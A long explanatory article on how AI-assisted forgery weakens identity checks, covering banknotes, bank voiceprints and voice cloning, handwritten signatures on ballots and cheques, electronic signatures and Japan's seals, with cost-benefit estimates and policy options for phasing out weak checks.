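A central bank can redesign its notes without persuading thousands of other institutions to agree. It can also cancel the old design, although not every issuer does. The Bank of England withdrew its paper notes, and by May 2025 people had returned 1,683 million paper £20 notes, leaving 160 million outstanding (Bank of England, 2025). The United States has never recalled its older notes, which remain a fallback like the magnetic stripe on a chip card, so forgers can still copy the weaker designs.

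A banknote has a physical feature that common colour copiers and printers cannot reproduce, but this advantage is temporary. Australia's Reserve Bank now suspects that 3D printing and AI may be helping forgers imitate security features (OverSixty, 2026). Issuers therefore have to keep paying for new designs.

Central banks could negotiate with the few main makers of copiers and image software, and most users had no reason to remove the block on copying banknotes. Openly downloadable voice and image models can't be controlled this way, because anyone can alter their own copy.

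Forgery is an offence almost everywhere. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to make a full-size, double-sided copy of a banknote, so legislators can ban the copy itself, and a machine can refuse to print it without blocking much legitimate work.

Anyone can easily check a note by feeling or tilting it, and people have a reason to check because whoever accepts a fake bears the loss. Even so, more than half of Australians surveyed say they rarely or never check their notes. Judson reports that some US retailers knowingly accept suspected fakes because a confrontation could endanger bystanders. The system can tolerate these lapses because banks check notes again by machine. Judson estimates that the average counterfeit lasts about a month, and Secret Service investigations suggest that few survive more than a couple of transactions.

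The need to spend fake notes also limits forgers, however cheaply they can print them. Someone has to pass each batch in person, and shops and police become more alert when fakes keep coming from the same customer or area. In Herley's terms, the attack does not scale. Forgers are looking for ways round this, including buying goods through online marketplaces, where they can spend many fake notes in one meeting. The post also makes it easier to supply fakes in bulk, though someone still has to spend them. *Surge in Australian Counterfeits from Asia* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Australian border officers found more than $2.5 million in counterfeits in over 330 packages during 14 months.

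## Voice verification by banks and tax offices

A bank that identifies callers by voice cannot give a customer a new voice when forgers learn to imitate the old one. People also give out samples of their voices whenever they post a video or speak in public. Banks have nevertheless accepted voices as proof of identity for more than a decade, and several large institutions still did so in 2026.

Cloned voices can fool both software that compares a caller's voice with a stored record and employees who think they recognize the caller. An institution can measure how often the software errs, adjust it or switch it off, but it has no such control over what its staff believe they hear, so the two problems need different remedies.

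### How a machine matches a voice

To enrol a customer in voice verification, an institution confirms their identity by its usual means and then records some of their speech. According to Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID*, customers of the British bank repeat the phrase "My voice is my password", and the system needs at least three strong recordings of it. Other systems use ordinary conversation. One that Amazon ran for call centres until May 2026 needed 30 seconds of speech to enrol a customer and, by default, 10 seconds to recognise one, according to *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, a manual from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS.

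Software then reduces the recording to a voiceprint, a list of numbers that represents features such as pitch, rhythm and loudness. When someone later calls and claims to be that customer, the software makes a new voiceprint from the call and computes a similarity score between the two. A common score for voiceprints u and v is their cosine similarity:

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

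The institution accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold it sets. In Amazon's system the threshold was a whole number from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but turns away more genuine customers who have a cold or a bad line.

An institution can choose the threshold by setting a target false acceptance rate, the share of other people's voices that the system wrongly accepts. Institutions under strict rules often aim for 0.01 per cent, which is also NIST's limit for strangers who make no effort to imitate the user.

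### Cloned voices against the threshold

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested a speaker-recognition system against cloned voices. They trained a model of a current design on more than a million utterances and set its threshold at a false acceptance rate of 0.01 per cent. They then chose 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women, from a public speech dataset. They trained three freely available cloning programs on 20 minutes of each person's speech and used each program to generate another 20 minutes in that person's voice.

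| Cloning program | What it does | Average similarity to the real speaker | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Turns text into speech | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS | Turns text into speech | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| RVC | Turns one person's speech into another's voice | 0.558 | 43.1% |

At a threshold that let in one stranger in 10,000, even the least successful cloning program got in more than 4,000 times in 10,000. Raising the threshold enough to stop most Bert-VITS2 clones would also lock out many real customers, because two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, and the average Bert-VITS2 clone scored in that range.

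These rates may not carry over to a particular bank. Hong and colleagues describe their targets as commercial systems, but they tested a model they had trained themselves on public recordings. The verification test did not simulate a telephone line, and it covered 50 speakers of one language. The programs also had 20 minutes of each person's speech, which is easy to find for a politician or a podcaster but harder to find for most bank customers. Hong and colleagues did not measure how the bypass rate changes with the amount of speech.

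The test may understate the risk in other ways. The rates are per attempt, and a caller who fails may be able to call again. The three programs were also not the newest available. Hong and colleagues tested newer ones only against a different defence, software that tries to detect synthetic speech.

### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

A voice-matching system checks whether the caller sounds like the customer, while a deepfake detector checks whether the sound came from a person at all. The detector also produces a score, and its operator chooses the cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more fakes but also rejects more real people. Researchers summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine speakers rejected. A perfect detector has an equal error rate of 0 per cent, and random guessing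 gives 50 per cent.

Hong and colleagues trained a detector on output from their three cloning programs. Its equal error rate was 0.83 per cent on new speech from the same programs, but 24.84 per cent on a set of 326 clips, 169 of which came from eight text-to-speech systems not used in its training. With so few clips, the second figure could be several points too high or too low, but that uncertainty is small compared with the thirtyfold increase.

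Changing the generator seems to have mattered more than changing the language. On two English test sets from 2021, the same Mandarin-trained detector had equal error rates of 3.48 and 4.59 per cent. Hong and colleagues conclude that the detector had largely memorised traces left by particular programs, such as small breaks in the sound wave. Some newer systems produce natural breathing and intonation and leave different traces. They report that new designs appear every month, while retraining a detector takes months or years.

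Background noise proved easier to deal with. When the noise had a tenth of the power of the speech, the equal error rate rose to 16.24 per cent, but adding realistic noise to the training recordings reduced it to 2.55 per cent. However, Goldstein and Sattar (2026) report in *The voice fraud threat to banking* that detectors which do well in the laboratory commonly lose accuracy on real calls, where compression and distortion degrade the sound. Both work for a company that sells fraud detection, so they have little reason to understate what detectors can do.

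By a rough estimate, adding a detector to the voice match would cut the share of GPT-SoVITS clones that pass from 56 per cent to about 14 per cent, assuming that the two programs' errors are independent and that the detector runs at its equal error rate on unfamiliar generators. The detector would also reject a quarter of genuine callers, which is too many for a call centre to tolerate. A looser cut-off would reject fewer of them but let more clones through.

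### Calls to abandon the voiceprint

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described a model that could imitate a speaker from 15 seconds of audio. The company held back a general release and urged phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told bankers and regulators at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some institutions still let customers move large sums with a voiceprint. He said AI had "fully defeated" that method, as Lichtenberg reported in *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (2025).

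Companies that sell voice authentication disagreed with OpenAI's advice, and ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024) dismissed it as a retreat. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since OpenAI sells synthetic speech and ValidSoft sells the voice authentication that synthetic speech undermines.

In July 2025, the US standards agency NIST published SP 800-63B-4, the volume of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* that covers logins. Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* states that biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used". Face recognition systems must be able to detect imitations, and iris and fingerprint systems should be able to. Voice is the only trait that NIST prohibits by name, and the ban applies even to systems that can detect imitations.

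Many voiceprint systems used over the telephone would also fall short of two other NIST rules, although these do not bind banks. NIST accepts a biometric only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a key stored on the user's phone, but some call centres accept the voice in place of security questions. NIST also recommends comparing the biometric on the user's own device, because central systems are more open to large-scale attacks. Call centres normally compare voices centrally.

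### Institutions that still offer it

Four large institutions still had pages promoting or explaining voice verification in 2026. They include the American investment firms Fidelity and Schwab and the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), one of the biggest public users of the technology.

| Institution | What it tells customers about security | Other checks or alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A voiceprint "cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere" | Security questions or "other secure methods" |
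| Schwab | Deepfakes are "no match for sophisticated technology" | Analysis of the device, carrier, network and background noise |
| Lloyds Bank | Only the customer can get in with their voice | Security questions, a security number or a password |
| Australian Taxation Office | Voice is "a secure way of confirming your identity" | Identity questions from an operator |

The table's wording for Fidelity comes from the company's current answers to customers' questions, and its wording for Schwab comes from Schwab's *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (2026). The tax office's claim about security, in ATO's *Voice authentication*, dates from 2021. The office confirms in its *Privacy notice* (January 2026) that it still uses voiceprints and that enrolment is optional.

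Some of these assurances do not address voice cloning. Fidelity and Schwab stress that they store an encrypted digital representation and not a recording. This protects customers if someone steals the database, but a cloning program learns from the customer's speech and does not need the stored voiceprint. Fidelity, Schwab and Lloyds also compare a voice to a fingerprint because each is unique. Uniqueness helps against a stranger who happens to sound similar, but not against a cloned voice.

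Schwab's layered approach is a better argument for voice verification. Its checks on the device, carrier and network do not depend on how the caller sounds, so a better clone does not weaken them. Its analysis of background noise is more vulnerable, because a forger who controls the audio can also change the background. Schwab gives no bypass rate for the whole system. If the other checks can stop a perfect clone, the voice check adds little security, and the reason to keep it is convenience.

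Computerworld reported that by 2018, more than 3.4 million people, or one in seven Australians, had used their voice to verify their identity with the Australian Taxation Office, and that this had cut the average time to handle an inquiry by 48 seconds. Before voice verification, the office's staff spent a combined 75,000 hours a year checking callers' identities, according to *Australian Tax Office deploys voice biometrics*, a case study by Nuance, which supplied the system.

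Voiceprints also help people who struggle with passwords and security questions. At Services Australia, which runs the country's benefits system, callers with a voiceprint don't have to remember a PIN, according to Australian Government Architecture, a federal guide to government technology. Security questions shut some people out. Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older New Zealand customer who failed her bank's questions in August 2025 and lost access to online banking. She said the experience had made her feel like a scammer.

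Voice checks also exclude some people. Lloyds says that someone with a speech impairment may be able to enrol, but it advises against Voice ID for anyone who uses a voice box or speech synthesiser, partly because some machines share the same voice. In *DRN 6253088*, a decision about Halifax, another British bank, the Financial Ombudsman Service accepted that voice recognition is not suitable or effective for every customer. Rules for carers vary by institution. Fidelity lets a person with authority over someone else's account enrol their own voice, while Lloyds says nobody can use Voice ID on a customer's behalf.

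Some disabled people speak with cloned voices. OpenAI described doctors who used 15 seconds of audio from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. A perfect detector of synthetic speech would reject her calls. Some disabled callers therefore need a way to verify their identity that doesn't depend on voice, even if detection improves.

Suppliers of the technology are moving in different directions. Amazon closed its service on 20 May 2026, but Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that it referred customers to another supplier of voice biometrics. Amazon was leaving the business and had not concluded that matching voices was unsafe. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) announces a new voice login for call centres, with a public preview from 31 August and optional one-time passwords.

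### What the saved time is worth

The inequality for deciding whether to keep or retire a practice compares the time it saves with the risk. The example below uses an imaginary call centre, and only two of its inputs come from published measurements.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a year that use the voiceprint (N) | 1,000,000 | Assumption |
| Staff time saved per call | 48 seconds | ATO, 2018 |
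| Cost of staff time | $30 an hour | Assumption |
| Loss from one successful attack, to bank and customer together (L) | $5,000 | Assumption |
| Bypass rate of the voice check (b_old) | 56% | Middle result in Hong and colleagues |
| Bypass rate of the replacement (b_new) | 1% | Assumption |
| Yearly cost of the replacement (R) | $0 | Simplification |

The yearly saving S is 1,000,000 × 48 seconds, or about 13,300 hours, which is worth $400,000 at $30 an hour. Each attack costs on average (0.56 − 0.01) × $5,000 = $2,750 more under the voice check than under the replacement. The saving therefore covers the extra losses from about 145 attacks a year, or one call in roughly 6,900. If attacks are more frequent than that, the call centre loses money by keeping voiceprints.

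The result depends a good deal on the inputs. Nuance's case study describes the saving as up to 48 seconds, and only for repeat callers. Its figures of 75,000 hours and about 8 million calls a year imply that an identity check took about 34 seconds on average across all calls, so 48 seconds is probably too high for the average caller.

| Change to one input | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6,900 calls |
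| The saving averages 34 seconds | 1 in 9,700 |
| The replacement costs $400,000 a year | 1 in 3,400 |
| The replacement lets 30% of attacks through | 1 in 3,300 |
| Other checks cut the voice route's bypass rate to 10% | 1 in 1,100 |
| The average loss is $500 | 1 in 690 |

Goldstein and Sattar cite 2024 data in which about one banking call in 750 "was flagged as potentially fraudulent". At that rate, this call centre would have about 1,330 flagged calls a year. If all of them were attacks on voiceprints, keeping the system would cost about $3.7 million a year in extra fraud, nine times what it saved.

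However, a flag is only a suspicion. Nearly all callers are genuine, so wrongly flagging one honest caller in 1,000 would account for about three-quarters of those flags. Some flagged callers are criminals who use their own voices and try to persuade an employee, or who target accounts with no voiceprint. The system may also miss good clones. With the original inputs, retiring voice verification is worthwhile if at least one flag in nine is a real attack on a voiceprint. The decision is close only if losses are small or the other checks are strong.

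### Leaving in stages

A bank with millions of enrolled customers can't easily drop voiceprints quickly, but it could phase them out, using as a model the "restricted" status that NIST gives to login codes sent by phone. These codes were the only method with that status when NIST published the guidelines, and NIST still allows them because some government services for the public need them. NIST made no such exception for voice comparison, so only institutions that the guidelines do not bind can phase it out gradually.

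An organisation that uses a restricted authenticator must offer an alternative, warn users, assess the added risk and plan a migration. All the institutions in the table offer another check, but at three of them it is usually a set of security questions. NIST requires the alternative to be unrestricted and strong enough for the level of security the service needs. Security questions are not among the types of authenticator it accepts, so they would not qualify.

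The duty to warn would require the biggest change in what customers are told. Fidelity currently tells customers that a voiceprint cannot be duplicated. In an honest notice, it would explain that software can copy a voice and describe the other ways to log in.

For the risk assessment, a bank would have to test its system against current cloning programs over its own phone lines, and repeat the test as new programs appear. The migration plan could begin by ending enrolment of new customers. The bank might then accept voice alone only for low-risk services such as balance inquiries, and require a second check for payments and changes of address or phone number. Finally, it would delete the voiceprints. The ATO already deletes them on request, although it may keep an anonymised version for fraud investigations for up to 18 months.

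An institution that stops accepting a voice as proof of identity can still use voice analysis as a warning signal. Amazon's system compared callers with a watchlist of known fraudsters, and the ATO sometimes creates voiceprints to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records. Errors are less dangerous in this use because the other checks still apply when the system misses a match. Cloning weakens this use too, because a known fraudster who speaks in someone else's voice will not match the list.

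### Replacements and whom they exclude

A bank may gain very little by replacing voiceprints with security questions. Lloyds and Fidelity already use questions when the voice check fails, so an impostor can claim to have a cold and get the questions instead. An optional voiceprint therefore leaves the older check open to attack and gives impostors a second target.

The strongest candidate is the passkey, a cryptographic key on the customer's device. When the customer signs in, the bank sends a random number, the device signs it with a private key that the bank never sees, and the bank checks the signature with a matching public key. The device ties the response to the bank's genuine web address, so a response given to a fake site does not work at the real one. NIST calls methods with this property phishing-resistant because they do not rely on the user to notice the deception. One-time codes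 are not phishing-resistant, because a criminal can persuade a customer to read one out and then use it immediately.

Passkeys work in websites and apps, so a call centre needs a way to connect them to a phone call. A bank can ask the caller to open its app, sign in there and confirm the call. NIST's rules suggest how to design this confirmation. NIST no longer accepts a prompt that only asks users to compare two numbers and approve, because people sometimes approve a request just to stop repeated prompts. The user has to copy a code from one channel to the other, which makes it more likely that they are taking part in the authentication.

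The ATO has built part of such a system for the reverse problem, in which a taxpayer doubts that a call from the tax office is genuine. Since April 2026, taxpayers have been able to use the ATO app to verify a call. If no notification arrives on the registered device within 30 seconds, the taxpayer should hang up, according to iTnews' *ATO adds in-app call verification to stop scams*. The ATO received almost 7,500 reports of impersonation in July 2025. It now recommends myID, the government's digital identity app, as the most secure way to sign in to its online services.

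An attack on New Zealand taxpayers' accounts suggests how much a second check can help. Attackers made more than 500,000 attempts on the accounts in March 2026, iTnews reported. Two-step verification kept them out of up to 900 accounts for which they had the correct password, but they got into about 300 whose owners had not switched it on. The attack used stolen passwords, so it does not show how well two-step verification would work against voice cloning. However, an attacker who has only a cloned voice faces the same obstacle.

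App confirmation excludes customers without a smartphone and those who are calling because they have lost theirs. Codes sent by text or phone call work on older handsets, but not in places with poor coverage. NIST therefore requires an alternative for every user, and it advises letting several people register the same phone.

Calling the customer back on a number already on file works with any telephone, but it takes more staff time than a voice match. It also fails if a criminal has taken over the number, so NIST's advice on phone codes, to check first for a recent change of SIM card or transfer to another network, applies here too. Customers may also not answer. Goldstein and Sattar cite surveys in which about 85 per cent of consumers no longer pick up calls from unknown numbers. A branch visit or a letter would suit some of the people these methods leave out, but would take longer.

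None of the replacements stops a customer from making a payment that a criminal has talked them into, because the real customer is using their own phone. Schwab says that criminals respond to better defences by manipulating clients into granting access themselves, and Goldstein and Sattar describe fraudsters who coach victims during the call.

### When a person recognises the voice

People recognise a familiar voice without a score or a threshold, and usually without thinking about it. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who took a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance. The caller said a relative was in hospital and needed money. The man transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour, then spoke to the real acquaintance, who had never called.

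The same weakness cost Fideuram, an Italian private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo, €95 million. In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction. Molesini told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

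This account comes from two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Corriere della Sera first reported the story in September, and il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) gave the same outline. Reuters' sources said no Fideuram executive is under investigation. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

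A ban on voiceprints would have made no difference, since the lawyer's call reached the chairman directly and no software checked it. Molesini got a second confirmation through a separate channel, as security advice recommends, but the criminals supplied it, so it was no substitute for calling Messina or the law firm on a number already on file. The check was harder to insist on because the finance department's instruction came from the chairman of the bank. A call-back rule for large transfers has to apply to the most senior people as well.

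Fideuram recovered roughly €53 million because it spotted irregularities in the transfers quickly and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. About €36 million is still missing after passing through a chain of accounts and into cryptocurrencies. The reported sums leave some €6 million unexplained. Fideuram limited the loss by checking the payments themselves, so the quality of the cloned voice had no effect on the check.

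## Handwritten signatures on ballots, cheques and contracts

A person signs by hand to agree to a contract, order a bank to pay, or swear that they are the voter named on a ballot envelope. A clerk or a program can also compare the signature with an earlier sample. Better forgeries make this comparison less reliable, but people can still sign to show that they agree. Card networks could drop the signature because almost nobody compared it. Ballots, cheques and contracts depend on the comparison to very different degrees.

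### How clerks and software compare signatures

Washington State votes entirely by post, so its counties compare signatures on a large scale. The voter signs the return envelope, and a county employee, typically trained by the state police, compares the signature with those in the voter's registration file. *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022), by the Office of the Washington State Auditor, found that reviewers apply the statewide criteria differently. Some looked for at least three similarities, while others could not say how many they needed. Experienced reviewers sometimes disagreed with one another, and so did the auditors.

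Signature-checking software scales a scanned signature to a standard size, removes the background and measures features such as slant, proportions and spacing. Newer programs use a neural network to turn the image into a list of numbers and score its similarity to the sample on file. Some US counties let software accept clear matches and send the rest to staff. A scan gives less information than the original paper, on which a document examiner can study pen pressure and places where the writer hesitated.

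Researchers have built models that take a few samples of someone's handwriting and write new words in the same style. General image models can edit a signature into a scanned document, and a pen plotter, which moves a real pen, can put a generated signature on paper in ink. The main advantage for a forger is that a model can produce a slightly different signature each time. Nobody signs in exactly the same way twice, so identical signatures look suspicious.

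Signatures were easy to forge long before generative models. Anyone with one sample and a bright window can trace it. Getting the sample is often harder, and a model cannot reliably reproduce a signature without one. The effort needed for forgery has therefore probably fallen less for signatures than for voices. The ballot and cheque figures below do not separate AI-made signatures from traced ones, so they do not measure how often forgers use these models.

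### Rejected ballots in Washington

If a Washington county doubts a signature, or the envelope has none, more officials review the envelope. If they share the doubt, the county "challenges" the ballot and must try to contact the voter, who can "cure" it by confirming or updating their details. Voters have until the county certifies the result, three weeks after a general election.

Washington counties rejected 0.72 per cent of about 4.2 million ballots in the 2020 general election, excluding late ballots. InvestigateWest's *Why does Washington state reject tens of thousands of ballots?* attributes almost 24,000 rejections to mismatched signatures. The rate ranged from 0.04 per cent in Columbia County to 1.50 per cent in Franklin County. After adjusting for age, race, education and income, the auditor's office estimated that ballots in two counties were 18 times as likely to be rejected for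 a mismatched signature as ballots in another.

| Group of voters | Share of ballots rejected, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 21 | 2.68% |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.17% |
| Black | 2.49% |
| Hispanic | 1.57% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 1.24% |
| White | 0.63% |

The figures by race are less certain than those by age because Washington does not record voters' race, so the auditors estimated it from surnames and addresses. With other factors held constant, Black voters were still twice as likely as white voters to have their ballots rejected, and the youngest voters were almost three times as likely as the oldest. Counties rejected first-time voters' ballots at more than five times the rate of experienced voters'. In the eight counties with the largest share of potential Latino voters, people with Hispanic-sounding names were nearly four times as likely as others to have their ballots rejected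 for a mismatched signature, according to InvestigateWest's *Latino voters have higher than average ballot signature rejection rates*.

The auditors found no racial pattern in the inconclusive cases, so clerks' prejudice does not seem to explain these gaps. Young people have had less practice at signing, and their signatures may have changed since they registered. People who learned to write in another language may sign less consistently in English. Clerks who judge every envelope by the same standard will reject more ballots from people whose signatures vary more, although the auditors could not confirm that this caused the gaps.

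The auditors also tested whether counties had made the right decisions. They ran a random sample of more than 7,200 signatures through software, then had trained reviewers check every case where the software disagreed with the county or flagged a possible forgery. They estimated that 98.7 per cent of decisions were appropriate. That figure measures agreement between reviewers, because the test did not involve asking voters whether they had signed. When the software and the county both accepted a signature, no reviewer checked it, so a forgery good enough to pass both would have counted as a correct decision.

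Voters cured 65 per cent of challenged ballots in the audited counties with low rejection rates and 50 per cent in the others. This suggests that at least half of the challenges fell on people who were entitled to vote, though some of them had forgotten to sign. Some mismatches happen because someone signs a housemate's envelope by mistake.

By a rough calculation, few of the rejections could have stopped a forger. If one envelope in 10,000 carried a forged signature, which is probably far too many, there would be 420 forgeries among 4.2 million ballots. Even if clerks caught them all, they would make up less than 2 per cent of the 24,000 mismatches. The check may also deter forgers, which rejection figures can't measure. But a forger also needs the voter's own ballot envelope, which AI does not make easier to steal, and risks discovery when the real voter tries to vote.

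### The identity number in Texas

Some states have turned to identity numbers. In 2021 Georgia replaced signature matching on postal ballots with a check of driving licence or other identity numbers. A Texas law passed the same year requires a driving licence number or part of a Social Security number on both the application for a postal ballot and the return envelope. Texas kept the signature, but a matching number creates a presumption that it is genuine.

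Texas first used the rule statewide in the March 2022 primary, when counties rejected 12.38 per cent of postal ballots, or almost 25,000, according to WNYC's *Almost 25,000 mail-in ballots were rejected in Texas*. The rate had been under 2 per cent in the 2018 midterm and under 1 per cent in 2020, according to Texas Tribune's *More than 12% of mail-in ballots were rejected in Texas* (2022). At the 2018 rate, counties would have rejected fewer than 4,000 of the roughly 200,000 postal ballots returned in the primary. They also rejected 12,000 applications for postal ballots.

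The number rule accounts for nearly all of the increase. In Harris County, which includes Houston, it caused all but 31 of 6,919 rejections, according to figures from the campaign group Texas Impact. The number had to match the one on the voter's registration record, so a voter who had registered with a Social Security number could fail the check by writing a correct licence number.

The rejection rate fell to roughly 3 per cent by that November's general election, so much of the damage came from the way Texas introduced the rule. The state could have filled the gaps in its records from the driving licence database first and accepted either number. It could also have run the new check for one election without rejecting anyone, to see how many genuine voters failed. Some of the damage continued after that first election. According to the Texas Tribune's *Texas’ mail-in voting rules pushed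 voters to cast ballots in person* (2025), some voters responded to the rules by not voting at all.

A number also has a weakness as proof of identity, because anyone who learns it can copy it perfectly, and companies have leaked millions of Social Security numbers. Its advantage is that two clerks comparing the same digits will reach the same answer.

### Who pays for a forged cheque

A cheque is a signed order to a bank to pay someone. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, determines who bears the loss when the signature is forged. A forged signature does not count as the customer's, and a bank may charge an account only for cheques that are "properly payable" (Appellate Court of Illinois, 1988), so the bank normally bears the loss. A customer who fails to check statements and report forgeries promptly can lose the right to a refund,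 unless the bank was careless too.

Later revisions of the code allow the loss to be split according to how careless each side was. Under these revisions, a bank that pays cheques by automated processing does not fail to take ordinary care merely because nobody examined the signature. Checking millions of cheques by eye would cost more than the forgeries it caught, and banks bear most of the forgery losses either way. Banks therefore kept the signature but stopped comparing it, in line with the inequality for keeping or retiring a practice.

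Thieves often don't need to forge the signature. A common method is to steal a cheque from the post and wash off the payee's name and the amount with chemicals. The customer's genuine signature stays on the cheque, so even a perfect signature comparison would not detect the fraud. A better defence is "positive pay", in which a business sends its bank a list of the cheques it has issued and the bank refuses any that do not match. This is process-based trust in Ferrara's sense.

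Businesses have still been slow to give up cheques. The Association for Financial Professionals' *2025 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2025) found that 63 per cent of organisations faced cheque fraud in 2024, more than for any other payment method. In the association's 2026 survey, 72 per cent of organisations using cheques planned to continue. The survey also found that 74 per cent of organisations had suffered email compromise in 2025, in which criminals pose by email as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. A company that stops using cheques avoids cheque washing but still has to verify who is requesting a payment.

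### Ending US government cheques

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury to stop issuing paper cheques from 30 September, as far as the law allowed. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), states that Treasury cheques are 16 times more likely than electronic payments to be reported lost, stolen, undeliverable or altered. It does not give forged signatures as a reason. It allows exceptions for people without access to banking or electronic payments, for some emergency payments, and for national security and law enforcement. The Treasury can add others.

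In the 2025 fiscal year the US Treasury still printed 40.9 million cheques, although 97 per cent of federal payments were electronic. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Management of Federal Agency Disbursements* (2026) puts the cost at $3.07 each, 20 times that of an ordinary bank transfer. Replacing all of them would save about $120 million a year.

Tax refunds were the hardest test. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported that about 10 million people had received refunds by cheque in a single year. *2026 Filing Season* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives the results for early 2026.

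| Refunds issued by early April | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds by paper cheque | 2,816,000 | 493,000 |
| Average wait for a cheque | 13 days | 36 days |
| Time within which nine in ten cheques went out | 20 days | 57 days |
| Average wait for a direct deposit | 13 days | 13 days |

Paper cheques fell by more than 80 per cent partly because some were delayed. The IRS sent taxpayers without valid bank details a notice giving them 30 days to supply an account, and posted a cheque after six weeks if they did not. Some people whose refunds were missing from the April figures were still waiting for a cheque. By early May the IRS had sent about 4.2 million of these notices.

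People could ask for a waiver, but the process worked badly, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). The notice directed people to an online account, which most taxpayers do not have, and did not mention that they could also ask by telephone. It also left out information they needed to make the request. Those affected included people without bank accounts, some elderly people and taxpayers living abroad. In Texas and at the IRS, an agency changed the check or payment method before giving the people it excluded a workable alternative.

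The Treasury kept issuing some federal cheques after the deadline. In October 2025 it announced, in the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Notice to Financial Institutions Processing U.S. Treasury Check Payments* (2025), that it would still send a limited number where no alternative existed. In April 2026 it acknowledged that it needed more time. It also proposed letting the agencies that make the payments decide hardship requests, and adding an exemption for Native American land that lacks the infrastructure for electronic payment. In September 2026, O'Bannon (2026), in *Social Security is Phasing Out Paper Checks*, was still telling people who got their benefits by post to prepare for the change.

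### Contracts and electronic signatures

Contract law rarely depends on what a signature looks like. Many contracts need no signature, including most purchases in shops. English and American law require one for some contracts, such as sales of land, but a cross, initials or a typed name can be enough if the person meant it as a signature. If someone denies having signed, a court can consider a handwriting expert's opinion alongside emails, payments, witnesses and whether both sides carried out the deal.

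The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from refusing to recognise a contract or signature merely because it is electronic. It counts any electronic sound, symbol or process, including a click on a button, as a signature if a person attaches it to a record and intends to sign. The act does not force private parties to accept electronic signatures, and it excludes wills, some family law documents, eviction notices and most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including its rules on cheques. Under a law that nearly every US state has adopted, the party relying on an electronic signature can show in any manner that it was the other person's act, for example with evidence of how well the security procedure worked.

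The European Union's eIDAS regulation, which has governed electronic signatures since 2016, grades them by the strength of that proof.

| Level | What it requires | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Electronic data that a person uses to sign, such as a typed name or a pasted image of a signature | A court may not reject it merely because it is electronic |
| Advanced | A unique link to the signer, who it must identify and who must control the means of signing, and a way to detect later changes to the document | The same |
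| Qualified | An advanced signature made on a certified device, with a certificate from an approved provider | The same as a handwritten signature, throughout the EU |

Advanced signatures usually rely on a pair of cryptographic keys, as passkeys do. The signer's device signs a hash of the document, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text, and anyone with the public key can check the result:

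Verify(public key, hash of the document, signature) = valid or invalid

If someone changes the price in a digitally signed contract, the contract's hash changes and the signature check fails. The page may still show an image of a handwritten signature, but the image proves nothing, so forging it more convincingly doesn't help an attacker.

A certificate provider has to establish who the signer is before issuing a certificate, and a forger may get through that check with false documents. A valid signature also shows only that someone used the owner's key. A relative who knows the PIN can sign in the owner's name, and a criminal can talk the owner into signing. Simple electronic signatures have much less protection, since the evidence may be only an email address and a time. This is acceptable for many ordinary contracts because little money is at stake or because both sides carry out the deal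 without dispute.

### Japan's seals

In Japan, people have traditionally stamped documents with a personal seal instead of signing them. They can register one seal with the local authority, which issues a certificate showing its imprint, and use that seal for important transactions such as buying a house. For everyday forms they use an unregistered seal, often a mass-produced one with a common surname, which anyone can buy cheaply.

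During the pandemic, many people in Japan had to travel to their offices just to stamp papers with a seal. In June 2020 the government confirmed that a contract is generally valid without one. That September, the minister for administrative reform, Taro Kono, asked ministries to stop requiring seals unless they could justify them. In November he announced that they would drop the requirement for more than 99 per cent of 14,992 administrative procedures, keeping it for only 83. A law passed in May 2021 amended 48 statutes to remove seal and paper requirements, and most of it took effect that September. Marriage and divorce notices no longer need a seal, although couples may still use one.

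The change took about a year, partly because the government set the rules for its own forms and did not have to persuade banks or shops. It reduced security very little, because officials had no sample to compare an unregistered seal with, so the imprint proved only that someone owned a stamp. Most of the procedures that kept the seal involve a registered one, as in property and vehicle registration, where an official can compare the imprint with a certificate.

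### Dropping the comparison while keeping the act

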